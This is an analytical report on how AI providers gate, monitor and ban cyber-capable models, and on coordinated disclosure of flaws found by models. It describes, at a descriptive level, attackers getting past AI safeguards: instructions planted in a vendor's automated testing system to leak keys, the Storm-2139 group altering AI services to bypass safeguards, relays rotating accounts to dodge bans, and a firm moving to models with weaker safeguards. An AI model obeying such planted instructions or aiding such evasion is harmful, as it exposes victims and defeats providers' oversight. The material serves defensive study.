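A private company chose Glasswing's first members, which included some of the richest companies in the world. The reason was reach, since a fix by Microsoft protects many of its customers. Calder Freight could benefit without access to Mythos, provided it installed the patches. But software with few users can be very important to those who depend on it, and a criterion of an estimated 100 million people affected excludes its makers.

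The later tiers are more open, but only organisations can apply for the one that covers writing exploits. A skilled individual who earns a living from bug bounties can use Anthropic's Defense Access to confirm a flaw but cannot apply for that tier. A two-person testing firm in its first year might also fail to qualify, while a large bank could meet the requirements with documents it already has.

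An applicant's country can also matter. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, from October, says the company considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could force the applicant to hand over access. An honest hospital could therefore be refused access because of its government. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region.

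Even US allies can lose access to commercial AI models. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. One of the models, Fable 5, later became available again worldwide.

Anthropic has responded to the complaint about large firms mainly by helping defenders with fewer resources. In August it announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help secure open-source software. In October, in *Introducing the Anthropic Cyber Mission*, Anthropic (2026) offered open-source projects free, regular scans by its strongest models, and promised operators of critical infrastructure access to models and on-site engineers. Free scans are useful to volunteer maintainers, but they leave Anthropic in control of the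 model and send more reports to people who may already have too many.

### Stolen accounts and dishonest members

A verified account is more useful to a criminal than an ordinary one. The French-speaking activist GTG-50029 relied on stolen API keys, and a key stolen from a verified member could have helped even more.

Both companies have tightened their rules to reduce this risk. Members with Anthropic's Defense Access must now replace their API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December they may not use long-lived keys. For higher tiers, Anthropic also requires background checks, organisation-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network connections. OpenAI accepts API requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from network addresses that the customer has registered, so a thief would also need a way into the customer's network.

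These measures protect better against a stolen password than against an intruder already on a member's computer. A physical key protects the login, but malware can act through a session the real user has opened. Seven days is also a long time for a key to remain valid, given that criminals in one of the ShinyHunters cases took over a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

A member may also be dishonest from the start. Someone like the GTG-10007 student who was looking for a security job could plausibly have a real ID and a genuine certificate. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says that the company does not expect its checks to prevent all misuse and combines them with other safeguards. The checks make it harder for a banned user to return under a new name, and they give the provider a real person or company to hold responsible. But the provider still has to monitor members, which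 is harder than monitoring other users because writing exploits is part of a verified tester's normal work.

### Models without a gate

Many in the security industry complain that these rules restrict only the people who follow them. "Attackers have never waited for permission to use powerful AI," Mark Lambert of the security company ArmorCode said in a SecurityBrief article. ArmorCode is a member of Anthropic's programme, and Lambert was praising it, but his point also applies to anyone still waiting for approval, since a criminal can download an open-weight model without an identity check.

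Restricting a model therefore helps only while it is better than the models attackers can get elsewhere. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within six to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. If AISI's estimated lag of four to seven months for open-weight models also held for Mythos Preview, attackers could have downloaded a comparable model between August and November 2026.

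Once people can download an equally good model, the case for keeping an old one restricted is weaker, but there is still a case for restricting a new one at first. In the invented example, the nine excluded attackers would then lose nothing by being excluded. The 198 excluded defenders would lose less than before, but they may still need to build the software around the downloaded model. Flynn warns that teams using smaller open-weight models may have to do this from scratch. Flynn works for Google, which sells the alternative, but the difficulty is real. A large security company or an organised criminal group can build that software, but Calder Freight's IT manager probably can't.

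## What happens after an account is flagged, and does banning it work?

Suppose a monitor flags an account that was used all night to try passwords on Calder Freight's file server. The account could belong to the criminals, to a tester the company hired, or to an unrelated business whose API key the criminals stole. An investigator at the provider has to work out which it is while other warnings wait for review.

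Security teams triage warnings, which means sorting them by urgency. An attack in progress on a real company would normally come before somebody writing malware with no known victim. Anthropic designed its risk score to pick out accounts that deserve attention, but a score cannot show who is using an account. If criminals are using a stolen API key, closing the whole account would lock out an innocent business. The provider would do better to cancel the key and tell the business, because the criminals may have stolen other things too.

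### Finding the other accounts

An intruder with five accounts loses little when a provider closes one, so investigators look for things that accounts have in common. OpenAI's *Phishing and scripting support* (2025) describes how at least one ChatGPT account belonging to the Chinese-speaking group interested in Taiwan's chip industry was registered with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. The group's activity overlapped with that of groups the security companies Proofpoint and Volexity were already tracking. In *Cyber Operation* (2025), OpenAI linked another set of accounts to Russian-speaking criminals because the users posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel for such groups.

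Other clues are weaker. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes accounts that drafted emails to American officials in the name of a Hong Kong consultancy. The users wrote their prompts in the simplified characters of mainland China and worked mainland office hours, so OpenAI concluded that they were probably there. Because millions of people share those habits, such clues support a guess about the country but would not show that two accounts belong to the same person.

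Some investigations start with a tip. Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after hearing from All Eyes on Wagner, an investigative project. For accounts opened in bulk, Anthropic searches the metadata for signs of a proxy service, which relays requests and hides their origin.

### Stop the attack or watch it?

Once investigators have linked some accounts, they can close them immediately or leave them open while they look for the rest. Watching may reveal who the victims are, what the intruders took and which other accounts they use. But the intruders can keep using the provider's model in the meantime. Even an afternoon's delay could give a fast intruder time to do serious damage, since a ShinyHunters affiliate took over a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

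Anthropic closed the accounts of GTG-1002, the group behind the spying campaign of September 2025, as it found them. It waits longer when AI companies collect Claude's answers in bulk to train their own models, which it calls illicit distillation. In those cases it tries to identify the organisation first so that it can act against all of the organisation's accounts together. This difference makes sense because copying harms Anthropic gradually, whereas an intruder left active for another day may steal a victim's customer database.

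When a ban covers only part of a network, the traffic can move to the accounts that remain, as it did in one of the copying cases. Anthropic closed a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributes to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, and Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Anthropic does not say whether it knew of the second pool when it closed the first.

A provider can also take milder steps than a ban, such as asking for proof of identity. Anthropic may require it when it sees signs of unauthorised resale or of use from a country it does not serve, and it bans accounts that fail the check.

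### The ten days after Anthropic noticed GTG-1002

Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 is one of the few public descriptions of a whole response, though it gives no day-by-day dates.

| Time | What Anthropic disclosed | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Before mid-September 2025 | Operators posed as security testers and began the campaign | When they opened their first account, and how long they went unnoticed |
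| Mid-September | The sustained activity triggered detection | The exact day and the signal |
| The next ten days | Investigators mapped the campaign, closed accounts, warned organisations and worked with authorities | The number of accounts, and when each victim received a warning |
| Afterwards | Anthropic improved its classifiers and began building an early-warning system | How well the new measures work |
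| November | Anthropic published its report | Whether the group came back |

The missing dates matter because a victim's losses depend on how soon it was warned. An organisation warned on the second day could have changed its passwords before the intruders reached its database, but by the tenth day it might have had little left to protect. Anthropic might have good reasons for keeping victims' names secret, but it could publish the median time from detection to warning without identifying anyone.

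Anthropic warned affected organisations "as appropriate", so it may have decided not to warn some of them. A warning can also fail after the provider sends it. Calder Freight is not a customer of the provider, so its IT manager could mistake an email from an AI company about a break-in for another phishing attempt. To be useful, the warning would need to identify the machine, the stolen password and the times of entry, and the manager would need some way to check who sent it. The manager would also have to look for intruders who do not use the model, such as the teams that GTG-1002 seems to have given its access to.

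Authorities can do things a provider cannot, such as seize a server or arrest someone. Google Threat Intelligence Group writes that Google works with law enforcement "when appropriate", and Anthropic uses similar wording. These phrases describe what the companies choose to do, not what the law requires of them.

AI providers are the other main recipients of this information, since an attacker often uses more than one model. In October 2025, OpenAI confirmed that an actor it had already disrupted was the one Anthropic had recently reported, according to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025). In a later fraud case, Anthropic found that the operators of fake dating apps used Claude for conversation and other companies' models for pictures and short replies. It gave the details to those companies and to Apple and Google, whose app stores carried the apps.

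Such exchanges can help providers piece together an operation that each sees only in part. None of the three large providers reports how many warnings it sends to the others, how quickly it sends them, or what the recipients do with them. If one provider takes a month to tell another about the Calder Freight intruders, the second may already have deleted its logs.

Investigators also use what they learn to improve the monitors. After the propaganda case, Anthropic built automated detection based on the operation's typical behaviour, and Google changes both its classifiers and the model itself. This helps most against people who repeat their methods, because the training examples come from attackers the provider has already caught and contain little about those who behave differently.

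### What the threat reports let others check

The last step is publication, which for GTG-1002 came more than a month after the ten days ended. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish threat reports, but the three series are based on different evidence.

| Provider | Reports | Main evidence | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | March, August and November 2025, September 2026 | Traffic to Claude | Nothing technical for GTG-1002; network addresses and web domains for several cases in 2026 |
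| OpenAI | Several a year since February 2024 | Traffic to ChatGPT, compared with public posts and other companies' findings | Social media posts, and overlaps with groups that others track |
| Google | January and November 2025; February, May, September and November 2026 | Traffic to Gemini, Mandiant's investigations and separate research | Names of malware and tools, and techniques by ATT&CK number |

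Google has the broadest view of attacks because its Mandiant investigators examine victims' machines. Outside researchers can sometimes confirm part of what Google reports. For example, the security company ESET had identified the PROMPTSPY spyware before Google analysed it further. Anthropic gives far more detail about what attackers asked a model to do, but it is usually the only party that has seen the conversations.

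OpenAI publishes most regularly but has reported little on intrusion lately. Its February 2026 report covered scams, covert propaganda and the suspicious emails to American officials. Three later reports covered only propaganda: *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) in June, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) in August, and *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* in October. This does not show that intruders have stopped using ChatGPT, because OpenAI may be detecting fewer of them, stopping them before there is much to report, or choosing to publish other cases.

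If Calder Freight found one of GTG-20006's addresses in its logs, it would have good evidence that the spies had been in its network, but not of how much of the work a model did. Even when a report lists many indicators, readers therefore have to take the provider's word for its most striking claims, about autonomy and uplift. An outside auditor could test those claims against a sample of the provider's logs without publishing anyone's conversations.

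OpenAI often acknowledges, as it did in its February report, that it cannot independently verify scammers' claims. In that report, it judged the success of two scams largely from what the scammers typed into ChatGPT. The same problem affects intrusion cases, since criminals exaggerate to each other and to their customers.

None of the three series supplies the figures needed to judge enforcement as a whole: how many accounts each provider closes for intrusion, how long they had been active and how many closures it later reverses. The total of more than 40 networks that Nimmo and colleagues gave in 2025 mixes intrusion with scams and propaganda.

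### Do the reports advertise, or instruct?

Anthropic hopes its published reports will help other developers recognise the same patterns on their services, and help governments and civil society understand the threat better. Publication also lets outsiders criticise the reports. Kevin Beaumont complained that the GTG-1002 report lacked indicators, and his complaint may have led Anthropic to begin including them.

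The companies have commercial reasons to publish too. Anthropic ends its report on GTG-1002 by asking why anyone should keep developing models that can do such damage, and answers that the same abilities are crucial for defence. It recommends that security teams try AI, and mentions that its own investigators used Claude extensively on the case. Near the top of its May 2026 report, Google invites readers to book a product demonstration, and towards the end it praises two of its own security agents. In June, OpenAI chose to expose people who had criticised the company and the building of American data centres, on which its business depends.

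A provider's commercial motive may affect which cases it publishes, though it does not make the findings false. A provider has more reason to publicize a dramatic attack it stopped than an unremarkable one it missed for a year.

Attackers might also learn from these reports. Google's May report includes a table that describes publicly available programs for pooling accounts and hiding who uses them. Defenders can use the table to recognise traffic from these programs. A beginner could use it to find them, though experienced attackers already have them. The risk is greater when a report explains how someone got past a safeguard whose weakness hasn't been fixed.

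Providers can reduce this risk by publishing what happened to the victims and sending the technical details privately to those who can fix the problem. In a lawsuit over stolen AI access, Microsoft similarly kept the offenders' prompts out of its court filings so that they would not spread further.

### What a ban takes away

A banned attacker loses an account, and perhaps some money and saved work. How much that matters depends on how long the account worked and how quickly the attacker can replace it:

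share of time with access = time before the ban / (time before the ban + time to replace the account)

The numbers in this table are invented:

| Time before the ban | Time to replace the account | Share of time with access |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 1 day | 91% |
| 10 days | 1 hour | 99.6% |
| 2 hours | 1 day | 8% |
| 2 hours | 1 hour | 67% |

Faster detection helps much more when accounts are hard to replace. An attacker with a stock of spare accounts can switch almost immediately, and so has access nearly all the time whatever the provider does. But spare accounts cost money. In the last row, the attacker would use up about 240 accounts in a 30-day month, compared with three in the second row. Someone stealing from a bank might accept that expense, but it could make a scheme aimed at companies as small as Calder Freight unprofitable.

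A ban can also interrupt an attack at a bad moment for the attacker, and it cuts off access to the conversation history. A group like GTG-1002, whose scaffolding kept its own records, would lose less than someone who relied on a single long chat.

Some banned users return, but nobody appears to have published how many banned attackers do. Nimmo and colleagues use the word "recidivism" for a propaganda operation, probably Russian, that came back to ChatGPT after an earlier ban. The Russian-speaking malware developer had planned for losing accounts and used each one for a single improvement.

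A provider that tried to measure how often banned attackers return would count only those it recognised. If it banned 100 attackers, 60 came back and it recognised a quarter of those, it would report 15 returns. Better detection the following year might raise the figure to 30 even if the same number came back. A provider could partly correct for this by comparing its findings with those of other companies that track the same groups, as OpenAI could have done with Proofpoint and Volexity. Publishing how long recognised attackers stayed away and whether they returned to the same activity would also help.

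### Stolen keys and false resellers

Many attackers do not need to open a new account because they can steal or buy access to somebody else's. Anthropic says a thief can resell a stolen key, use it to run attacks on computing that someone else pays for, and conceal their role, because the activity appears to come from the key's owner.

Attackers undermine enforcement most when they hide behind other people's accounts. The French-speaking activist GTG-50029 wrote a program that searched public software packages for access keys left in them, checked which ones worked and rotated between them. The activist's requests blended in with those of the keys' owners. When the provider cancelled one key, the activist could presumably continue with the others. ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks, during which they broke into a French retail chain and continued attacking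 a non-profit organisation.

The owner of a stolen API key can sometimes notice the theft before the provider does. A small business that normally spends $50 a month would notice a bill for thousands of dollars, while a large company might not notice the extra spending for weeks. Spending limits and a separate key for each program would make the theft easier to spot.

Stolen keys supply a trade in discounted access. Brokers buy them from thieves, and resellers rotate through them until each key reaches its limit. Some resellers also cheat their customers. GTG-50021, a group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers, advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole the customers' Anthropic logins, which the group sold to other resellers. In a similar scheme, criminals offered fake copies of AI tools, including Claude Code, that kept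 stealing new logins from the same computer after the victim had replaced the old ones. A provider that only cancelled the stolen logins would have to keep cancelling new ones.

Other thieves target gateways, which are programs that connect a company's software to several AI models and so often hold keys for all of them. In March 2026 criminals calling themselves TeamPCP tampered with LiteLLM, a widely used gateway, and Google Threat Intelligence Group warned that the attack could expose a considerable number of AI keys. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes further attacks on LiteLLM gateways in which intruders collected passwords and keys and used victims' machines to mine cryptocurrency.

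According to Anthropic, a Russian-speaking criminal it calls GTG-50020 attacked hotel-booking and financial companies before turning to AI companies. The criminal had taken about 26 gigabytes of data from one of the earlier victims, hoping to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it. The criminal then planted instructions in an AI vendor's automated testing system, which followed them and disclosed the vendor's keys for several providers' models. From then on, the criminal used those keys to run attacks, including further attacks on the vendor.

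GTG-50020 then used the same infrastructure to attack about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, repeating the method with small changes. The criminal was trying to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and tried more than a dozen routes, all of which failed. Anthropic stresses that the stolen keys came from its customers and that nobody broke into its own systems. That distinction matters for judging Anthropic's security, but it may not reassure customers whose keys were stolen and used in attacks.

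### Accounts by the hundred

Attackers can also create their own accounts in bulk. In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group described a growing market in programs that register accounts automatically, pool them and relay requests through them. People who use these programs get premium features through free trials and avoid usage limits, and they lose little when a provider closes one account.

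Google connected two China-linked groups to such tools. One, UNC6201, tried to use a program that registers premium accounts and immediately cancels them. The other, UNC5673, which has attacked governments in South and Southeast Asia, used a relay that combines Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. If Google closed the group's Gemini accounts, the relay could send the next request to one of the other two companies. Google observed the tools and their use but did not publish how many accounts either group had or how long the accounts lasted.

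Google recommends that providers look for the relays' network patterns instead of judging each account separately. A relay can also carry traffic from innocent customers, some of whom only want a discount or live in a country without official access. Blocking the whole relay will probably stop some attackers, but also cut off many people who have at most violated the provider's terms of service.

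Identity checks should make new accounts harder to create, since documents are harder to produce in bulk than email addresses. But criminals can get around these checks by exploiting real people's identities. GTG-50020 ran a fake verification site for other online services, where victims proved their identity to the real service while the criminal captured the approved session. Anthropic does not report that the criminal used this against an AI provider, but providers that rely on identity checks should expect someone to try.

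### Moving to another model

Even a perfect ban by one provider would not stop someone from using another. Axios reported that some of the Chinese-speaking users whom OpenAI banned in 2025 had planned their phishing system with ChatGPT but intended to run it on DeepSeek. In February 2026 OpenAI described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a propaganda campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without OpenAI's model. The status reports also described running Chinese models on the organisation's own computers.

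That case concerns propaganda, which can be done with a less capable model than breaking into a network. An intruder who switches models after a ban might end up with one that is worse at finding flaws or makes more mistakes, and so could lose time and victims. With an open-weight model, though, the intruder would no longer have to worry about a ban.

Attackers' behaviour suggests that they still consider the best commercial models worth some effort to access. GTG-50020 tried a dozen routes to an unreleased model, which it probably would not have done if an open-weight model had worked as well. The two Chinese propaganda operations in OpenAI's June report used ChatGPT although they could have used Chinese models. OpenAI could not determine why, but the operators may simply have preferred a tool they knew.

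Stronger safeguards can succeed where a ban fails, because they also apply to every new account. Anthropic reports that Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, tried to collect Fable's answers on cybersecurity tasks to train its own model. Fable's safeguards spoiled so many of the answers that Zhipu gave up. Its staff then turned to Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, expressly because they judged the safeguards there to be weaker. An intruder could make the same comparison, so each provider has a reason to care how well its competitors' models and its own older models are protected.

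### Microsoft's suit against Storm-2139

A lawsuit can reach people and equipment that a ban doesn't affect. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a lawsuit the company filed in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024 against ten unidentified people in a group it calls Storm-2139. They had collected customers' keys from public sources, used them to enter AI services, including Microsoft's, altered the services to get around their safeguards, and resold the access. The buyers mainly made sexual images, many of celebrities, so the case concerned stolen access, not intrusion with a model's help.

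The court issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which allowed Microsoft to seize a website the group depended on. When the court unsealed the filings in January 2025, members began guessing each other's identities in their chat channels. Several apparently wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another, and others published the lawyers' personal details.

In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names because of possible criminal investigations, and it was preparing to refer the case to American and foreign authorities. Law360's court listing for the case, *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024), reports the seizure but no final judgment. No public record shows that anyone paid damages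 or went to prison.

Microsoft calls the suit a strong deterrent and cites the members' quarrels as evidence. The quarrels show that the group was alarmed, but not that its members stopped selling access or that other resellers took notice. The group probably lost customers when it lost the website. By 2026 Anthropic and Google were describing a larger and more organised trade, although it might have grown even faster without the suit.

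## How is a vulnerability found with AI reported and published?

Banning attackers and suing resellers does not fix the flaws that attackers use. Fixing the flaw in Calder Freight's delivery website would stop every intruder who depends on it, including one with an open-weight model. But the person who finds the flaw has to tell the people who can fix it without alerting those who would exploit it. The usual solution is *coordinated disclosure*, in which the finder reports the flaw privately and publishes it later, by an agreed or stated date.

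### From a suspicion to an advisory

If a researcher's model finds a possible flaw in the delivery software, the researcher has to reproduce it before reporting it, because a model can describe a convincing flaw that does not exist. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), which covers flaws the company finds in other people's software, lists the typical contents of the company's reports: the likely damage, the affected versions, and steps or a small program that demonstrate the problem.

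The researcher then has to find out who maintains the faulty code. If the delivery software uses a component from an open-source project and the fault is in that component, the project's maintainers have to fix it and the software company has to adopt the fix. The researcher sends the report to a security email address or through a private form, because a public bug list would reveal the fault to everyone.

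The next stage is the *embargo*, when both sides keep the flaw secret while the maintainer prepares and tests a patch. Open-source projects have trouble keeping the secret until the embargo ends because their code is public. Project Zero (2019), a set of answers from a Google team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, treats a public source-code change that fixes a flaw as usually equivalent to disclosure, even if nobody labels it a security fix.

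The maintainer, or another authorised body, also assigns a CVE number so that everyone can refer to the flaw by the same name. OpenAI generally assigns CVE numbers to flaws in software it distributes but not to those on its own servers. Finally, the maintainer releases the patch with an advisory that names the affected versions, and the finder publishes the technical details at the same time or some weeks later.

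Anthropic lets maintainers decide whether to publish an advisory, and has seen some projects release fixes without one. Calder Freight's IT manager, whose scanner looks for CVE numbers, could easily miss such a fix, but an attacker who compares the old code with the new would notice it.

### Why finders set deadlines

Security researchers argued for decades about how much to publish. Under *full disclosure*, the finder publishes everything at once. Users can then protect themselves and the maintainer has to act, but attackers learn of the flaw on the same day. Under *non-disclosure*, the finder tells nobody or only the maintainer, and users stay exposed to anyone else who discovers the flaw. Coordinated disclosure is a compromise, but it still leaves room for disagreement about who decides when the secrecy ends.

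Google's researchers left that decision to software makers for over a decade. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never came. Project Zero therefore adopted a deadline of 90 days. By July 2025 it had applied the deadline to 2,131 vulnerabilities. It had published 95 of them without a patch, and it counts the other 95.5% as fixed in time. One software maker's response became 40% faster over seven years. These are good results, but many of the reports went to companies with paid security staff, such as Microsoft, so they are weaker evidence of how a deadline affects volunteers.

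Project Zero also had to defend publishing unfixed flaws. It argued that this hardly helped attackers, because a typical report covered only one part of an attack, and anyone able to build the rest could probably find flaws without help. That argument depended on exploits being hard to write. In *Policy and Disclosure*, which explains Project Zero's new rules, Silvanovich (2026) now advises software makers to assume that attackers can exploit a flaw almost as soon as the patch appears. Exploits that are easy to write are a reason to keep embargoes short, but they also make it more dangerous to publish a flaw that is still unfixed when the embargo ends.

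A simple model shows what a short embargo can gain. If an attacker has a probability p of finding the flaw on any given day, the chance that one finds it during an embargo of T days is:

chance of discovery = 1 − (1 − p)ᵀ

With p at 0.1%, the chance over 90 days is about 9%. With p at 1%, it is about 26% over 30 days and 60% over 90. A shorter deadline helps users only if the maintainer also works faster. If the patch takes 60 days regardless, a 30-day deadline lets any attacker read about the flaw 30 days before users can fix it.

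### The rules of three large finders

Project Zero changed its rules on 13 November 2026, and Anthropic announced new ones three days later. The table lists the rules in force in early December and the changes already scheduled. The OpenAI column is based on the company's September 2025 policy.

| | Project Zero | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 90 days; 60 from 2 February 2027; 30 from 3 January 2028 | None fixed; usually waits for the maintainer's consent | 90 days; for reports from 1 January 2027, 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 for others |
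| Flaw already under attack | 7 days | May publish without consent | 7 days, with up to 7 more on request |
| Human check before a report | No separate rule; the team reports only flaws with demonstrated impact | A security engineer reviews every report | A human researcher has generally confirmed the flaw |
| Limit on volume | None stated | None stated | Tries to agree a pace before sending many reports to one project |
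| Technical details | At the deadline, fixed or not | No fixed time | Generally 45 days after a patch; 30 under the new rules |

Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* is the simplest of the three. Until November, the team waited 30 days after a timely patch before publishing details, to give users time to install it. A flaw fixed on day 47 became public on day 77, and one fixed on day 90 became public on day 120. Both now become public on day 90, so for now the new rule is stricter only towards makers that take more than 60 days to fix a flaw.

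Silvanovich gives two reasons for dropping the extra 30 days. Attackers can work out the flaw from the patch, so the delay gives a false sense of secrecy. The team also finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it used to find a few a year, too many to negotiate with the maker over whether each one counts as fixed. It will still track fixes, but they no longer affect the publication date.

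The deadline shortens in steps because software makers objected to a sudden cut. They feared that attackers would learn of unfixed flaws while companies were still improving their processes. They also warned that staff would fix flaws reported by Project Zero before more serious flaws that had no deadline, and that companies with no chance of meeting the deadline might stop trying.

OpenAI, by contrast, does not commit to a strict timetable. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) introduced the policy in June 2025 as preparation for AI systems that would find more flaws. Under the policy, OpenAI may publish if a maintainer cannot be reached or has not acted with "appropriate diligence". A volunteer with a difficult fix may welcome this flexibility, but it gives a slow company less reason to hurry, and neither can tell in advance when OpenAI will publish.

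Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) says the company shortened its deadlines because another model is increasingly likely to find the same flaw and because models can help with fixes. If a maintainer does not answer, Anthropic will try to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* says maintainers who are making progress may get 14 extra days, and harder cases, such as software in critical infrastructure, may get longer.

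Anthropic has not always kept to its existing 90-day deadline. In November it acknowledged that some high- and critical-severity flaws had passed the deadline without publication, and it gave their maintainers another 30 days. The extension was considerate, but maintainers feel little pressure from a deadline they expect the finder to let pass. Project Zero has made exceptions to its deadline in only five cases in 12 years, including Spectre and Meltdown, two processor design flaws.

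### The early notice

Within about a week of reporting a flaw, Project Zero publishes the name of the software maker, the product and the date of the report. For example, its *Reporting Transparency* (2025) listed two flaws in Microsoft Windows that the team reported on 17 July 2025, with a deadline of 15 October, but gave no technical description.

Willis (2025) announced the practice for Project Zero to help companies that build other people's components into their products. A phone's owner is protected from a flaw in a chip's driver only after the chip maker has fixed it, the phone maker has adopted the fix and the owner has installed the update. With early notice, the phone maker knows that a fix is coming.

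In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) said he had "mixed feelings" about the change. Project Zero had argued in its earlier answers that knowing only that a product has a flaw is of no real use to an attacker, since all complex software has flaws. That argument is less convincing now that an attacker can set a model to search the named product overnight. The notice still reveals very little if the product is as large as Windows, but it narrows the search considerably if the product is a small program.

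### One flaw, two calendars

Suppose a finder reports a high-severity flaw in Calder Freight's delivery software on 8 February 2027, when Project Zero's 60-day rule and Anthropic's 30-day rule should both apply. The maintainer releases a patch on 8 March.

| Date | Under Project Zero's rules | Under Anthropic's rules |
|---|---|---|
| 8 February | Private report | Private report |
| By about 15 February | Public notice that a report exists | – |
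| 23 February | – | Outside coordinator, if the maintainer has not replied |
| 8 March (day 28) | Patch | Patch; Anthropic may share first details |
| 7 April (day 58) | – | Full technical details |
| 9 April (day 60) | Full technical details | – |

The two policies produce almost the same result because the maintainer released a patch quickly. If the patch had taken until 5 April, Project Zero would have published four days after it. Anthropic would normally have published on 10 March, or on 24 March with an extension, which is 12 to 26 days before users had a patch.

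In either case, if Calder Freight has not installed the March patch by June, the criminals will have had about two months to read the details and longer to study the patch.

### When the finder is a model

Big Sleep, an AI agent built by Google DeepMind and Project Zero, has one of the longest public records of any AI system that finds vulnerabilities. In November 2024 Google announced that Big Sleep had found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a small database program built into many phones and applications. Google had told the developers in October, and they fixed the flaw the same day, before it reached an official release. In August 2025 Google listed Big Sleep's first 20 reported vulnerabilities. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the agent had found and reproduced each one by itself, but that a human expert checked the reports before they were sent. The public tracker shows what Google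 reported and when, but not how many false leads the experts discarded, so outsiders cannot use it to judge how well the agent would perform without expert review.

Few finders can give every report that much attention when a model produces thousands of them. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had sent maintainers 5,087 findings, and outside security firms had reproduced and confirmed 1,862 of them. The other 3,225 went to maintainers without that check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unsorted findings, and Anthropic warns that they may include false positives. Its new deadlines do not apply to findings that no human has reviewed, such as those from OSS Scanner, its free scanning service for open-source projects.

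A finder can also do more of the maintainer's work. A correct fix, for example, saves a maintainer more time than a warning does. In June 2026 the security company Trail of Bits and OpenAI started Patch the Planet, in which engineers sort the models' findings and help fix them. According to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), the first week turned up hundreds of bugs across 19 projects. The company's engineers filed 51 public reports and proposed 64 code changes, while many other findings were still under embargo.

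**Severity.** Models tend to give the vulnerabilities they find high severity ratings. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) used Anthropic's public records in September to compare Claude's ratings with those of maintainers, where both were available. Claude had rated 91.5% of these findings high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. A maintainer knows whether an attacker can reach the faulty code in normal use, but a model reading one file may not. Maintainers may also play down flaws in their own work, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 40 points.

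The severity rating matters more under Anthropic's new rules, because it determines whether the deadline is 30 or 45 days. Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's view of severity, so a maintainer who wants two more weeks has a reason to choose "medium". Project Zero avoids arguments over ratings by setting the same deadline regardless of severity. Silvanovich points out that a flaw's severity affects the damage to users but not the likelihood that attackers will find it. Damage is still a good reason to fix some flaws before others, so a single deadline works best for a team that, like Project Zero, reports only serious flaws.

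Models that search the same code often find the same flaws. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains that some of its totals fell between October and November because many reported findings turned out to duplicate its own. Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. More worryingly, Google said in July 2025 that its Big Sleep agent had found another SQLite flaw that attackers already knew about and were preparing to use.

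The two PHP flaws that maintainers patched in October 2026 also had more than one finder. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* account, the security company Calif found a critical flaw using GPT-5.6 Sol, and another company, Wiz, found both flaws independently. OpenAI and its partners spent two months helping the maintainers prepare. OpenAI then proposed a general procedure, which Zorz (2026) describes in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response*. Maintainers and researchers first confirm the flaw and test a fix, partly by having models try to get around it. They then tell selected distributors, hosting companies and security firms, involve governments, inform a wider group, and keep helping after the patch is released.

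OpenAI would choose the early recipients by how many others they protect, how long they need and whether they can keep a secret, but the maintainers would make the final decision. Project Zero normally refuses to share reports this way because, in its experience, sharing under embargo leads to leaks, slower patches and inconsistent choices about who is included. The PHP case is a reasonable exception, because hosting companies could protect many websites whose owners would not have installed a patch that day. For a flaw in Calder Freight's delivery software, telling many people early would increase the risk of a leak and protect hardly anyone.

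**Credit and labels.** Researchers build careers on credit for the flaws they find, and companies that pay bounties usually pay only the first person to report a flaw. OpenAI generally does not take part in bounty programmes. It credits its discoveries to "OpenAI Security Research - Aardvark", after its flaw-finding agent, and may also name a person or a system. Anthropic labels reports that originated with AI, while Project Zero's policy does not require a label. Maintainers can use a label to decide which mistakes to look for, such as an inflated severity rating, but a tired volunteer may also set aside a sound report because of it.

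Anthropic also keeps a public ledger that could help settle who found what. For each finding it publishes a *hash*, a short code computed from the full description. Nobody can recover the description from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the description, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text has not changed. The hash does not prove the date in the ledger, which comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash first appeared. A rival who claimed an earlier discovery would need a saved copy of the ledger to check when the hash first appeared.

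### The European Union's reporting duty

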